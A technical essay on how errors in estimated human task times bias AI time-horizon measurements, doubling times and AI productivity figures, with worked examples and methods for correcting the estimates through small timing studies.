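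Suppose *b* is 0.7 and the estimates are right for 15-minute tasks. A 4-hour task is 16 times as long, but its estimate is only about 7 times as long (16^0.7). A true horizon of 4 hours is therefore estimated at 1 hour 44 minutes. Each time the true horizon doubles, the estimated horizon grows by a factor of only about 1.6 (2^0.7), so it takes 1/0.7 times as long to double. A true doubling time of 4 months is estimated at 5.7 months.

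The slope of the curve changes from β to β/*b*, which makes the AI system look more consistent than it is. Its estimated 80% horizon is 40 minutes, so the ratio between the two horizons falls from 4 to 2.6.

### Random noise

If each estimate is the true time multiplied by a random factor unrelated to the task's length, the errors push horizons away from the middle of the task suite rather than canceling out.

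Suppose the log times in a suite follow a normal distribution centered on 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 2.0, so that about two thirds of the tasks take between 2 minutes and just under 2 hours. The noise in the log estimates has a standard deviation of 1.05. Because 4-hour tasks are more common than 18-hour tasks in this suite, a task estimated at 8.6 hours is more likely to be a 4-hour task with an overestimate than an 18-hour task with an equally large underestimate. Tasks with that estimate typically take 4 hours, so a system that solves half of all 4-hour tasks also solves about half of these, and its measured horizon is 8.6 hours instead of 4.

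In general, if *m* is the mean log time, *S* the spread of the true log times and *s* the spread of the noise,

log(estimated horizon) = *m* + (log *h* − *m*)(1 + *s*²/*S*²)

Here the last bracket is 1.28. Horizons below the middle move down, so a true horizon of 1 minute is estimated as 28 seconds. Because the estimates are more spread out than the true horizons, horizons seem to double every 3.1 months instead of every 4.

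### Estimates that lack information

A model that sees only a short ticket makes a different kind of error. If it is calibrated, tasks it puts at 4 hours take 4 hours on average, though some take 1 hour and others 16. The true time is then the estimate multiplied by a random factor, whereas with noise the estimate was the true time multiplied by a random factor.

Random errors in the time estimates leave the 50% horizon roughly unchanged. Among tasks estimated at 4 hours, the AI system succeeds more than 50% of the time on those that are really shorter and less than 50% of the time on those that are really longer, and the two effects balance. They don't balance at the 80% horizon, because the success rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points on the easier tasks but can fall much further on the harder ones. With a random factor of the same size as before, the estimated 80% horizon is 45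 minutes instead of an hour.

If the estimates have a log correlation of only 0.46 with true times, as Claude's did on the software tickets, the 80% horizon falls to about 30 minutes. The estimates also cluster near the middle, so only about one task in 800 would have an estimate of 4 hours or more, although one in 12 in this suite truly takes that long. With so few long estimates, the researcher would have to extrapolate to find the 50% point.

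| Error in the times | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 months |
| All estimates twice too long | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4 months |
| Compression, *b* = 0.7 | 1.7 hours | 40 min | 5.7 months |
| Random noise | 8.6 hours | 65 min | 3.1 months |
| Calibrated but missing information | 4 hours | 45 min | 4 months |

Real estimates usually mix several of these errors. Regressing log measured time on log estimate helps separate them. In these examples, the slope would be 1 for a constant factor or missing information, 1.43 for compression and 0.78 for noise.

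### How noise affects METR's horizons

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of the noise in its own task times. It measured the noise in timed attempts by comparing people who had completed the same task, and the noise in researchers' estimates by using tasks where a researcher had written down a figure before anyone completed the task. About 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the task's true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3. The standard deviations on the log scale are 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single attempts. Averaging *n* attempts reduces the 0.78 to 0.78/√*n*, so a task with four successful attempts has a standard deviation of 0.39, much lower than the 1.05 for a task with only an estimate.

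Nobody can remove unknown noise from a list of times, but it is easy to add more. METR therefore used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Multiply every task's time by a random factor with the same spread as the noise it already contains, then fit the horizon again. METR created 200 datasets like this at each of several noise levels and left only the very shortest tasks unchanged.
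2. Fit a curve to how the horizon changes with the amount of added noise.
3. Extend that curve backward, to the point where it has subtracted as much noise as the original data contained.

METR assumed that each added dose of noise multiplies the horizon by the same factor. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an average factor of about 1.57 per dose. One extra dose would raise the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to almost 19 hours, and removing one would lower it to 7 hours 38 minutes.

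That assumption holds exactly in the invented suite above. Adding the same amount of noise again raises the estimated horizon from 8.6 to 18.4 hours, the same ratio as from 4 to 8.6, so extending the curve backward recovers the true 4 hours. However, the method requires a correct estimate of the noise already in the times. If that noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 and a researcher assumed 1.05, the estimated horizon would be 6.2 hours before the correction and 2.9 hours after it.

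METR stresses that its result is uncertain. When it added one dose of noise to the Opus 4.6 data, the middle 95% of the simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Overall, it judges that noise in the times could account for about 30% of the 50% horizons of the strongest models, but it can't rule out any share from 0% to 60%.

Two other results make a moderate reduction more believable. METR tried several shapes of success curve, and four of them gave Opus 4.6 horizons of roughly 8.4 to 12 hours before the correction but 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it, a much narrower range. In a much simpler test, METR set every task time above 8 hours to exactly 8. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so a few wildly overestimated long tasks do not explain the long horizons.

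Opus 4.6's time horizon therefore seems more likely to be 7 or 8 hours than 12, though both estimates lie inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of doubt than the noise. When it left out the public tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes before the correction for noise and to 5 hours 20 minutes after it.

For models before Claude Opus 4.5, noise in the task times made little difference to 50% horizons, which makes sense if those horizons were closer to the middle of the suite. Noise lowered nearly all the 80% horizons because it flattens the success curve. For Opus 4.6, noise also raised the 50% horizon, which mostly canceled the effect of the flatter curve, so the corrected 80% horizon was only 9% higher.

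### Five minutes or two hours?

The 80% horizon can depend heavily on whether an analyst treats scatter as noise in the human times or as real variation in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, fits an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The model treats the human times as exact, so scatter from bad time estimates counts as real variation in difficulty.

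METR's 80% horizon for the newest model in the comparison, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes. The reanalysis gives about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length. For a randomly chosen task of a given length, it gives about 5 minutes, because very hard tasks lower the success rate. The second definition is more useful for predicting success on a new task.

A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model, using the same second definition, had given 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician had kept tasks with estimated times separate from tasks with timed baselines, so noise in the estimates did not count as variation in difficulty. This may not explain the whole difference, since the two statistical models also differed in other ways and used different versions of the data.

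If horizons grow exponentially, switching from the 110-minute definition to the 5-minute one delays the date when AI reaches a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. The 22-fold difference in the horizon adds only 20 months because horizons double quickly.

### Why the growth rate is more robust

When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human times in METR's data, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including versions where the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. METR similarly found in its January 2026 note that independent noise in the timings had a minimal effect on the trend. It argued that even errors that grow with task length would not matter much, because the longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

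The argument works well for the long-run trend. If the estimates are right for the shortest tasks and gradually drift until they are twice as long as they should be for the longest, then over a 10,000-fold range *b* is 1.08 and the doubling time shortens by only 7%. For *b* to reach 0.7 over the same range, the estimates for the longest tasks would have to be about 16 times too short relative to those for the shortest.

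Recent trends cover a much smaller range, so the same error matters more. If the best horizon rises from 30 minutes to 6 hours in 18 months, its doubling time is 5.0 months. But if the estimated times are right at 30 minutes and twice the true values at 6 hours, the horizon appears to reach 12 hours and the doubling time appears to be 3.9 months. A reader could easily mistake this for an acceleration.

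Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the real data. Most of METR's longer tasks have no timed baseline, so if researchers consistently misjudge how long these tasks take, METR's estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025 could be wrong. Independent noise can also create a false acceleration when it raises only the newest horizons. METR's correction suggests that the horizon for Opus 4.6 was 57% too high, which is about two thirds of a doubling, or nearly three months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

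### What an 80% saving depends on

Studies of time savings often report a percentage:

saving = 1 − time with AI / time without AI

A reported saving of 80% means that the work took a fifth as long with AI, which is a time savings factor of 5. If the estimated time without AI is *k* times the true time, the true saving is 1 − 0.2*k*, which is 60% at *k* = 2 and zero at *k* = 5. Underestimating the time with AI by the same factor has the same effect, and the two errors multiply. If the estimate without AI is double the true time and the estimate with AI is half the true time, the true saving is only 20%. If both estimates are double the true times, the errors cancel.

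Anthropic reported a time saving of about 80% across 100,000 Claude conversations, using Claude's estimates of how long the tasks take with and without AI. Claude has no record of work done after a conversation ends, so the figure probably overstates the saving, as the company acknowledges.

Anthropic cites randomized trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as one negative result. If the true saving in its conversations were 14% to 56%, the ratio of the two estimated times would have to be 2.2 to 4.3 times too high. Errors of that size are possible, but the trials used older models and different tasks, so they don't show how large the error is.

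The same error in the estimated times changes a small saving much more than a large one. Claude estimated that one kind of curriculum work would take 4.5 hours without AI and took 11 minutes with it, a saving of 96%. If the 4.5-hour estimate were twice the true time, the saving would still be 92%. For checking diagnostic images, the estimated saving was 20%. If the estimated time without AI were again twice the true time, the task would take 60% longer with AI than without it.

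Independent errors raise the ordinary average of time savings factors even when they have no overall bias. For example, if two tasks both have a true factor of 5 but are estimated at 10 and 2.5, the ordinary mean is 6.25. Averaging the logarithms avoids this, and Anthropic does so in its productivity calculation.

### From conversations to 1.8% a year

Claude estimated three of the inputs to Anthropic's figure of 1.8 percentage points a year in extra US labor productivity growth:

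- how long each task takes without AI
- how long it takes with AI
- how many hours a week people in each occupation spend on each of their tasks

For the third input, Claude estimated the weekly hours spent on each task in an occupation's O*NET list, and Anthropic converted those hours into shares of working time. By these estimates, programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. An error that multiplies all of an occupation's hours by the same factor doesn't change the shares. But if Claude overestimates the share of time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, the estimated productivity gain rises in proportion. Anthropic calls these shares only approximate.

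The calculation takes the logarithm of each task's time savings factor and multiplies it by the task's share of the occupation's time and the occupation's share of US wages. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations count as having no gain. The calculation adds up the results and spreads the total over ten years, so 1.8 points a year means a total of about 0.18 on the log scale. If the tasks with a gain typically have a factor of 5, whose logarithm is 1.61, they must make up about 11% of all work, weighted by wages.

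This makes it possible to work out roughly how the result changes if all the times without AI are too long:

| Estimated time without AI | True factor | True saving | Productivity gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 80% | 1.8 points |
| 1.5 times too long | 3.3 | 70% | 1.3 points |
| 2 times too long | 2.5 | 60% | 1.0 points |
| 3 times too long | 1.7 | 40% | 0.6 points |
| 5 times too long | 1 | 0% | 0 points |

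A twofold error removes more than 40% of the gain. Anthropic's other assumptions can matter just as much. Its calculation assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years and that the conversations represent all instances of a task, although people tend to bring Claude the ones they think it can handle.

The rule for which tasks to count affected the result more than a twofold error in the times did. Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation on a million Claude.ai conversations and again got 1.8 points. They counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations and chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier result, so the match does not independently confirm it. When they included tasks with as few as 15 conversations, the gain rose to about 5 points.

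The adjustment for task failures roughly halved the gain, to 1.2 points with Claude.ai data and 1.0 with API data. If the estimated times without AI were also twice as long as the true times, the same rough calculation would reduce the gain to 0.7 and 0.6 points, respectively.

Even this adjustment may still overstate the gain, because multiplying each task's gain by the success rate assumes that failed attempts take no time. Suppose a job takes an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, and the AI succeeds 60% of the time. Appel and colleagues' method gives a speedup factor of 2.6. But a person who always tries the AI first and does the job alone when it fails needs 12 minutes plus 40% of an hour, or 36 minutes on average, which is a factor of 1.7. Appel and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that workers may use AI only on the parts of a task where it works. That is plausible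 for experienced users, but less so for someone who finds the mistake after reading the whole answer.

They also considered bottlenecks. A teacher might plan lessons faster with AI, for example, but spend just as long in the classroom. When they assumed that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points before the adjustment for failures, and to 0.8 (Claude.ai) and 0.6 (API) after it. If workers could instead easily shift toward the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain before the adjustment would be 2.2 to 2.6 points. Because the result depends so much on these assumptions, the time estimates support the conclusion that the gain is possibly large much better than they support any precise figure.

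### Why METR calls its factors soft upper bounds

METR studied coding transcripts and found time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13 for the seven technical staff it studied. It treats each person's factor as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised that person's productivity.

The judge probably overestimates the time without AI, as the comparison with staff estimates suggested. If its estimates were twice as long as they should be for everyone, the range of factors would become 0.75 to 6.5, and the person with the lowest factor would have been slower with AI.

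People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which such work made up 27% of what employees did with Claude, compared with about 47% for the one METR employee who checked. This work usually has some value, but less than its length suggests. If it had no value, a factor of 4 would fall to 2.1 at a 47% share. If the judge's time estimates were also double the true times, the factor would fall to about 1.1.

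Another reason is that the transcripts cover only the part of the day spent with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours with a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the day contains 20 hours of work and the overall factor is 2.5. This calculation assumes that the researcher has 16 hours' worth of coding to do. If the researcher instead had four hours' worth of coding and four hours of meetings, AI would shorten the day from eight hours to five, a factor of 1.6.

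The bound is not strict because the errors don't all shift the result in the same direction. The researcher might save even more time on other work, such as writing with a chatbot, which the coding transcripts don't include. METR considers this unlikely for its own staff.

The employee with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. Running agents in parallel may well save a lot of time, but it also makes low-value work easier to produce. With seven people in the study, METR couldn't separate the two effects.

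### Why resampling misses a shared error

METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from its suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the horizon. Some tasks appear several times in a draw and others not at all. The spread of the horizons over many draws shows how much the result depends on which tasks and attempts were in the data.

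Each task keeps the same human time in every draw. Suppose the true horizon is 4 hours and correct times would give an interval of 2 to 8 hours. If every time is three times as long as it should be, the horizon in every draw will be too, and METR would report 12 hours with an interval of 6 to 24. The interval is still as wide in relative terms, but it no longer contains the true value. Adding more tasks with the same error would only narrow the interval around 12 hours.

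Resampling captures some of the independent noise, because each task is drawn with its own error. This may be why the intervals widened by only 14% when ErnestScribbler included uncertainty in the human times. But resampling can't show that noise has shifted the horizon away from the middle of the suite, because every draw contains the noise.

Many errors are partly shared. Researchers who estimate long tasks may all forget the same kinds of delay, while also making separate mistakes on each task. If the errors have a spread *s* and any two of them have a correlation ρ, the average error over *n* tasks has a spread of

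*s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

METR's January 2026 suite has 26 tasks of eight hours or more that lack timed baselines. With *s* = 1.05 and independent errors, the average error across these tasks would typically be a factor of 1.2. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would be a factor of 1.7, and adding more tasks could not bring it below 1.6.

Testing a curve on held-out tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian did, doesn't reveal a shared error either. If all the human times in the suite doubled, their curve's predictions would be just as accurate, but every horizon would be twice as long.

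Confidence intervals measure sampling error but not bias, so they can be more misleading in very large datasets, where sampling error is small. If the logarithms of Claude's estimates had a standard deviation of 1.5, the sampling error of their average over 100,000 conversations would be about 0.5%. A twofold bias would be more than 100 times larger.

A shared error of this kind may explain why most of the METR staff's own estimates of their time savings fell below the 90% intervals. METR calculated those intervals by resampling each person's days. This accounts for unusually productive or slow days, but not for an error shared across all the days, since the same judge estimated the times for every day.

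## Correcting estimates with a small timing study and reporting them

Timing people on a few of the tasks can reveal an error that resampling can't, such as every estimated time being twice as long as it should be. The timings also show how large the correction should be, so a researcher with 400 estimated times can put them on the right scale without timing people on all 400 tasks.

### Adding the average error

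A standard way to make this correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It builds on survey sampling, where statisticians combine cheap information about everyone with expensive measurements of a few. For task times, it works like this:

1. Estimate the time of every task and average the logarithms of the estimates.
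2. Time people on a random subset of the tasks. For each one, subtract the log estimate from the log measured time, then average these errors.
3. Add the average error to the average from step 1.

Suppose a language model's estimates for 400 software tasks average 4.38 in log minutes, which is a geometric mean of 80 minutes. The researcher picks six tasks at random and times people on them:

| Task | Estimate | Log estimate | Measured time | Log measured time | Error |
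|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update a test | 20 min | 3.00 | 15 min | 2.71 | −0.29 |
| Change a default setting | 30 min | 3.40 | 8 min | 2.08 | −1.32 |
| Read a new date format | 40 min | 3.69 | 50 min | 3.91 | +0.22 |
| Add a login check | 120 min | 4.79 | 40 min | 3.69 | −1.10 |
| Store the results of slow requests | 240 min | 5.48 | 150 min | 5.01 | −0.47 |
| Split a large module in two | 800 min | 6.68 | 240 min | 5.48 | −1.20 |

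The average error is −0.69, so people typically took half as long as the model estimated. The corrected average is 4.38 − 0.69 = 3.69, or 40 minutes.

The 95% confidence interval is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / *n* + variance of the log estimates / *N*)

where *n* is the number of timed tasks and *N* the number of estimated ones. The second term drops out if the researcher cares only about these 400 tasks and not about a wider population. With just six timed tasks, the multiplier should be 2.57 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of 21 to 76 minutes.

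Without the estimates, the six measured times would give a typical time of 45 minutes and an interval of 12 minutes to 3 hours. The estimates narrow the interval because they account for much of the variation in task length. They also show that the sampled tasks were slightly long, with a typical estimate of 91 minutes compared with 80 for the whole set.

The method makes no assumption about how good the estimator is; a bad one gives a wide interval. The method corrects the average but can make individual estimates worse. For example, halving the 40-minute estimate for the date format task gives 20 minutes, which is further from the measured 50.

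When estimates are typically twice the measured times, halving an AI system's time horizon is right only if that ratio holds at every task length. Otherwise, fitting a line to the timed tasks works better.

### When the estimates are poor

Adding the average error to the model's estimates can give a less certain answer than using the timed tasks alone. For example, if the tasks are all of similar length, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log time, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05, the timed tasks measure the average error less precisely than the average time.

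*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the estimates a weight λ:

corrected average = average log time of the timed tasks + λ × (average log estimate of all tasks − average log estimate of the timed tasks)

With λ = 1 this is the same calculation as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the estimates. If there are far more estimated tasks than timed ones, the best λ is the slope of log measured time on log estimate, which the fitted correction also uses. In this example it is about 0.25, assuming the errors are unrelated to the true times. With 16 timed tasks, the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.67 at λ = 1, 1.34 at λ = 0 and 1.29 at the best λ. *PPI++* finds that this weighting is essentially never worse than either extreme. However, a researcher can't estimate λ well from only a handful of timed tasks.

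Good estimates reduce the number of tasks that need to be timed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) puts the reduction at roughly the squared correlation between estimates and measurements. With Claude's log correlation of 0.46 on software tickets, 79 timed tasks would be enough where 100 would be needed without estimates. METR's transcript judge had a log correlation of 0.83 with staff estimates. If it correlated as well with measured times, 31 would be enough.

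### How many tasks to time

If the errors have a standard deviation *s* in log time, *n* timed tasks pin down a constant factor of error to within a factor of

e^(1.96*s*/√*n*)

METR's figure for its researchers' guesses is *s* = 1.05. With errors that large, timing 3 tasks determines the constant factor only to within a factor of about 3.3, timing 16 to within 1.7, and timing 50 to within 1.3. Getting within a factor of 2 takes 9 tasks, within a factor of 1.5 takes 26, and within 10% takes 466.

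These numbers apply only if the researcher already knows *s*. A researcher who estimates *s* from the same three tasks should use a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to a factor of about 14 in each direction. Three timings can reveal a gross mistake, such as confusing minutes with hours, but not much else.

### A second person or another task

One person's time is also a noisy measure of how long a task typically takes. METR puts the standard deviation of single timed attempts at 0.78, so the difference between an estimate and one person's time has a standard deviation of √(1.05² + 0.78²), or about 1.31. A second person lowers this to 1.19. The table shows how closely each design pins down the constant factor:

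| Timed tasks | If measured times were exact | One person per task | Two people per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

METR calculated the 1.05 by treating measured times as the true times, so that figure may already include some of this noise, and the last two columns may be slightly pessimistic.

With a budget for 32 attempts, timing 32 tasks once gives a factor of 1.6, while timing 16 tasks twice gives 1.8. For estimating the constant factor, timing a new task always helps more than having a second person repeat an old one, if both cost the same. A second person makes sense when the set contains only a few long tasks, or when one task has a large effect on the result. Some tests for circularity also need several timings per task.

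A study of this size is affordable for tasks of ordinary length. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said baselining cost over $150,000, or a little under $200 for each of the roughly 800 attempts, which averaged about three hours. At that rate, 32 attempts would cost around $6,000.

Timing many more tasks than this only slightly reduces the uncertainty in a time horizon, because the choice of tasks also adds error. METR estimates that this choice often makes its horizons uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction. If that error is independent of the error from timing a limited number of tasks, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 5.1 with 3 timed tasks, 2.6 with 16 and 2.2 with 50, and it would not fall below 2 however many tasks were timed.

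### Choosing the tasks

If you time only the tasks that are quick, cheap or easy to find people for, the confidence interval can be narrow and wrong, because a sample of short tasks can't reveal errors on long ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with house prices. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every method tested gave biased answers, including the one that used only the known prices.

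A purely random sample can still miss the long tasks. If 40 of the 400 tasks are long, a random sample of 16 will contain none of them nearly one time in five. It is safer to group the tasks by estimated time, which is available for all of them, and draw at random from each group.

Suppose the researcher times eight of the 360 short tasks and eight of the 40 long ones, and finds average errors of −0.2 and −1.6. Each timed short task represents 45 tasks and each timed long task only 5, so the average error for the whole set is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−1.6) = −0.34, and people typically take 71% of the estimated time. A plain average of the 16 errors would give 41%. For the horizon of a strong AI system, only the error on the long tasks matters, and people typically finish those in a fifth of the estimated time.

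If nobody finishes one of the chosen tasks, the researcher shouldn't replace it with an easier one, because that would make the sample unrepresentative again. The researcher can keep it by correcting the median instead of the mean, which Angelopoulos and colleagues' method also allows. Say 40% of all 400 estimates are an hour or less. In a random sample of 20 timed tasks, 9 have estimates of an hour or less (45%), but people finished 11 within an hour (55%). Adding that 10-point difference to the 40% gives 50%, so the corrected median is one hour. In this calculation, a task that nobody finished in eight hours counts as taking more than an hour.

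The researcher must also avoid using the timed tasks to write the prompt. If the researcher includes them as examples, or chooses the wording that fits them best, the errors will be smaller on them than on the other tasks. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their housing data it made the confidence intervals too narrow.

Setting some timed tasks aside for the prompt avoids this, but those expensive tasks then can't be used for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a more efficient method, which researchers could adapt to prompts. They would divide the timed tasks into five groups, write a prompt with examples from four of them, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. Every timed task then contributes to both the prompts and the correction.

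### Tasks too long to time

Nobody may be willing to pay for a random sample of 40-hour tasks. There are three cheaper options, each with its own assumptions.

A researcher can estimate how long a job takes by timing a sample of its parts. If the job is to convert 20 similar reports to a new format, the researcher can time people on four random reports and multiply the average by 20. This assumes that the times for the parts add up to the time for the whole job. The method works best on jobs that METR wouldn't count as long, since METR regards 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

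Splitting a task like that causes errors in both directions. Whoever divides it up gives away part of the solution, which makes the total too short. But each new person has to learn the project. That took about 80 minutes in METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, so dividing a job among ten people instead of one would add about 12 hours.

**Recording partial progress.** A person who reaches 3 of 10 milestones in eight hours would need about 27 hours in total if the milestones are equally long and the pace is constant. If the person spent the first two hours learning the project, the estimate falls to 22 hours. If the later milestones are harder, the total could be far higher. RE-Bench avoids this extrapolation by comparing scores at a fixed eight hours, so it can't extend the scale to longer tasks.

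**Giving a bound.** If six of eight people work for eight hours without finishing, the median time is more than eight hours, assuming they kept trying. The researcher can run the analysis once with 8 hours and once with a high but plausible time, such as 80 hours, and report both results. The choice of time hardly matters for an AI system with a 30-minute horizon that fails the task, but it can matter a lot for a system that solves it.

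METR ran a test similar to the low version of this analysis, capping all task times at eight hours. METR notes that this isn't a strict lower limit, because a task that takes two hours but was estimated at six keeps its inflated time.

### When uncorrected estimates are enough

A quick test is to see whether the conclusion changes when every time estimate is multiplied by three, and again when every estimate is divided by three. Epoch AI found that the highest of three models' estimates was typically a little less than three times the lowest. A factor of three is also about the size of error that three timed tasks could rule out.

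Ranking tasks of very different lengths passes this test because a constant factor doesn't change the order. Rough screening, such as separating tickets that take minutes from those that take days, also passes. If the estimates have no overall bias and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.05, only about one in 70 will be ten or more times too short. About one in seven will be at least three times too short, so the same estimates would be poor at separating two-hour tickets from six-hour ones. Growth rates also pass, but a constant factor can't reveal compression, so anyone reporting a growth rate should time some tasks at both ends of the range.

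Absolute horizons fail the test, which matters most when a horizon is used as a safety threshold. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR has suggested that AI may need a horizon of tens of hours to automate much of AI research and development, and a one-month horizon to do catastrophic harm to society.

Suppose a developer's policy takes effect at a horizon of 40 hours and its newest model has an estimated horizon of 25 hours, a factor of 1.6 below the threshold. To show that errors in the time estimates don't explain this gap, the developer would need to time about 30 tasks, with one person on each. The tasks would have to be near the threshold, because the bias in the estimates may differ on shorter ones. At 25 to 40 hours per task, that is 750 to 1,200 hours of work even if everyone succeeds. A developer who can't pay for this should treat the threshold as possibly crossed.

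Economic totals are even harder to estimate because they depend on hours rather than logarithms. Suppose the estimates for the 400 tasks in the first example average 200 minutes, or 1,333 hours in total. The six errors average −124.5 minutes, which lowers the total to about 500 hours. But one task, the split module, accounts for 560 of the 747 minutes of net error. The 95% interval for the corrected total runs from below zero to about 2,000 hours, so the six timings barely narrow it down, although they were enough to establish that the typical task takes less than 80 minutes. A study of total hours saved should devote most of its timing effort to long tasks.

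### What to report

Readers can judge a correction, or make one themselves, only if they know where the times came from. A report should state:

- the specification: who does the task, under what conditions and to what standard
- the full prompt and everything else the estimator received
- the exact version of the estimator and the date of use
- the source of each task's time
- the range of lengths over which the researchers compared estimates with measured times
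- the main result without the correction, and with at least one other estimator

For an invented study, this could be as short as the following:

> Times are for professional developers who are new to the project and work alone without AI tools (full specification and prompt in the appendix). We timed one person on each of 30 tasks, drawn at random within four groups of estimated length. The other 370 times are estimates from [model and version], made in [month]. People typically took 0.5 times as long as estimated (95% interval 0.3 to 0.8), so we halved the estimates. The timed tasks had estimates of 5 minutes to 9 hours, and 22 untimed tasks had longer estimates. The 50% horizon is 3.1 hours, or 6.2 without the correction. Two other models' estimates, corrected the same way, give horizons of 2.4 and 4.0 hours.

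The report should cover the 22 tasks beyond the validated range in a separate sentence, because their correction is a guess. If no times were measured, the report should state that, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* does.

METR's public data usefully mark each task's time as baselined or estimated. The *Notes* use these labels to repeat METR's original analysis with only the baselined tasks. The forecast hardly changed. With or without the estimated tasks, the trend pointed to AI doing month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if it included only models since GPT-4o. The *Notes* suggest that METR's estimates may have been good, or that most of the estimated tasks may have been too hard for any AI system to solve, so their exact times made little difference.

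The second explanation would not hold for stronger models. The contributor also suspects that baselined times are too short and estimated times too long. If so, progress would appear faster than it is once AI systems began to solve the tasks with estimated times.

A field with only two values omits important details, however. Nobody successfully baselined the contributor's own task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor says they reported honestly, but METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one. A more informative field would record who supplied the figure, what it was based on, and how many people tried the task and failed. METR has put the data for its original and January 2026 suites in a public repository, so anyone can repeat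 the comparison on newer models, which now solve many of the tasks that nobody timed.
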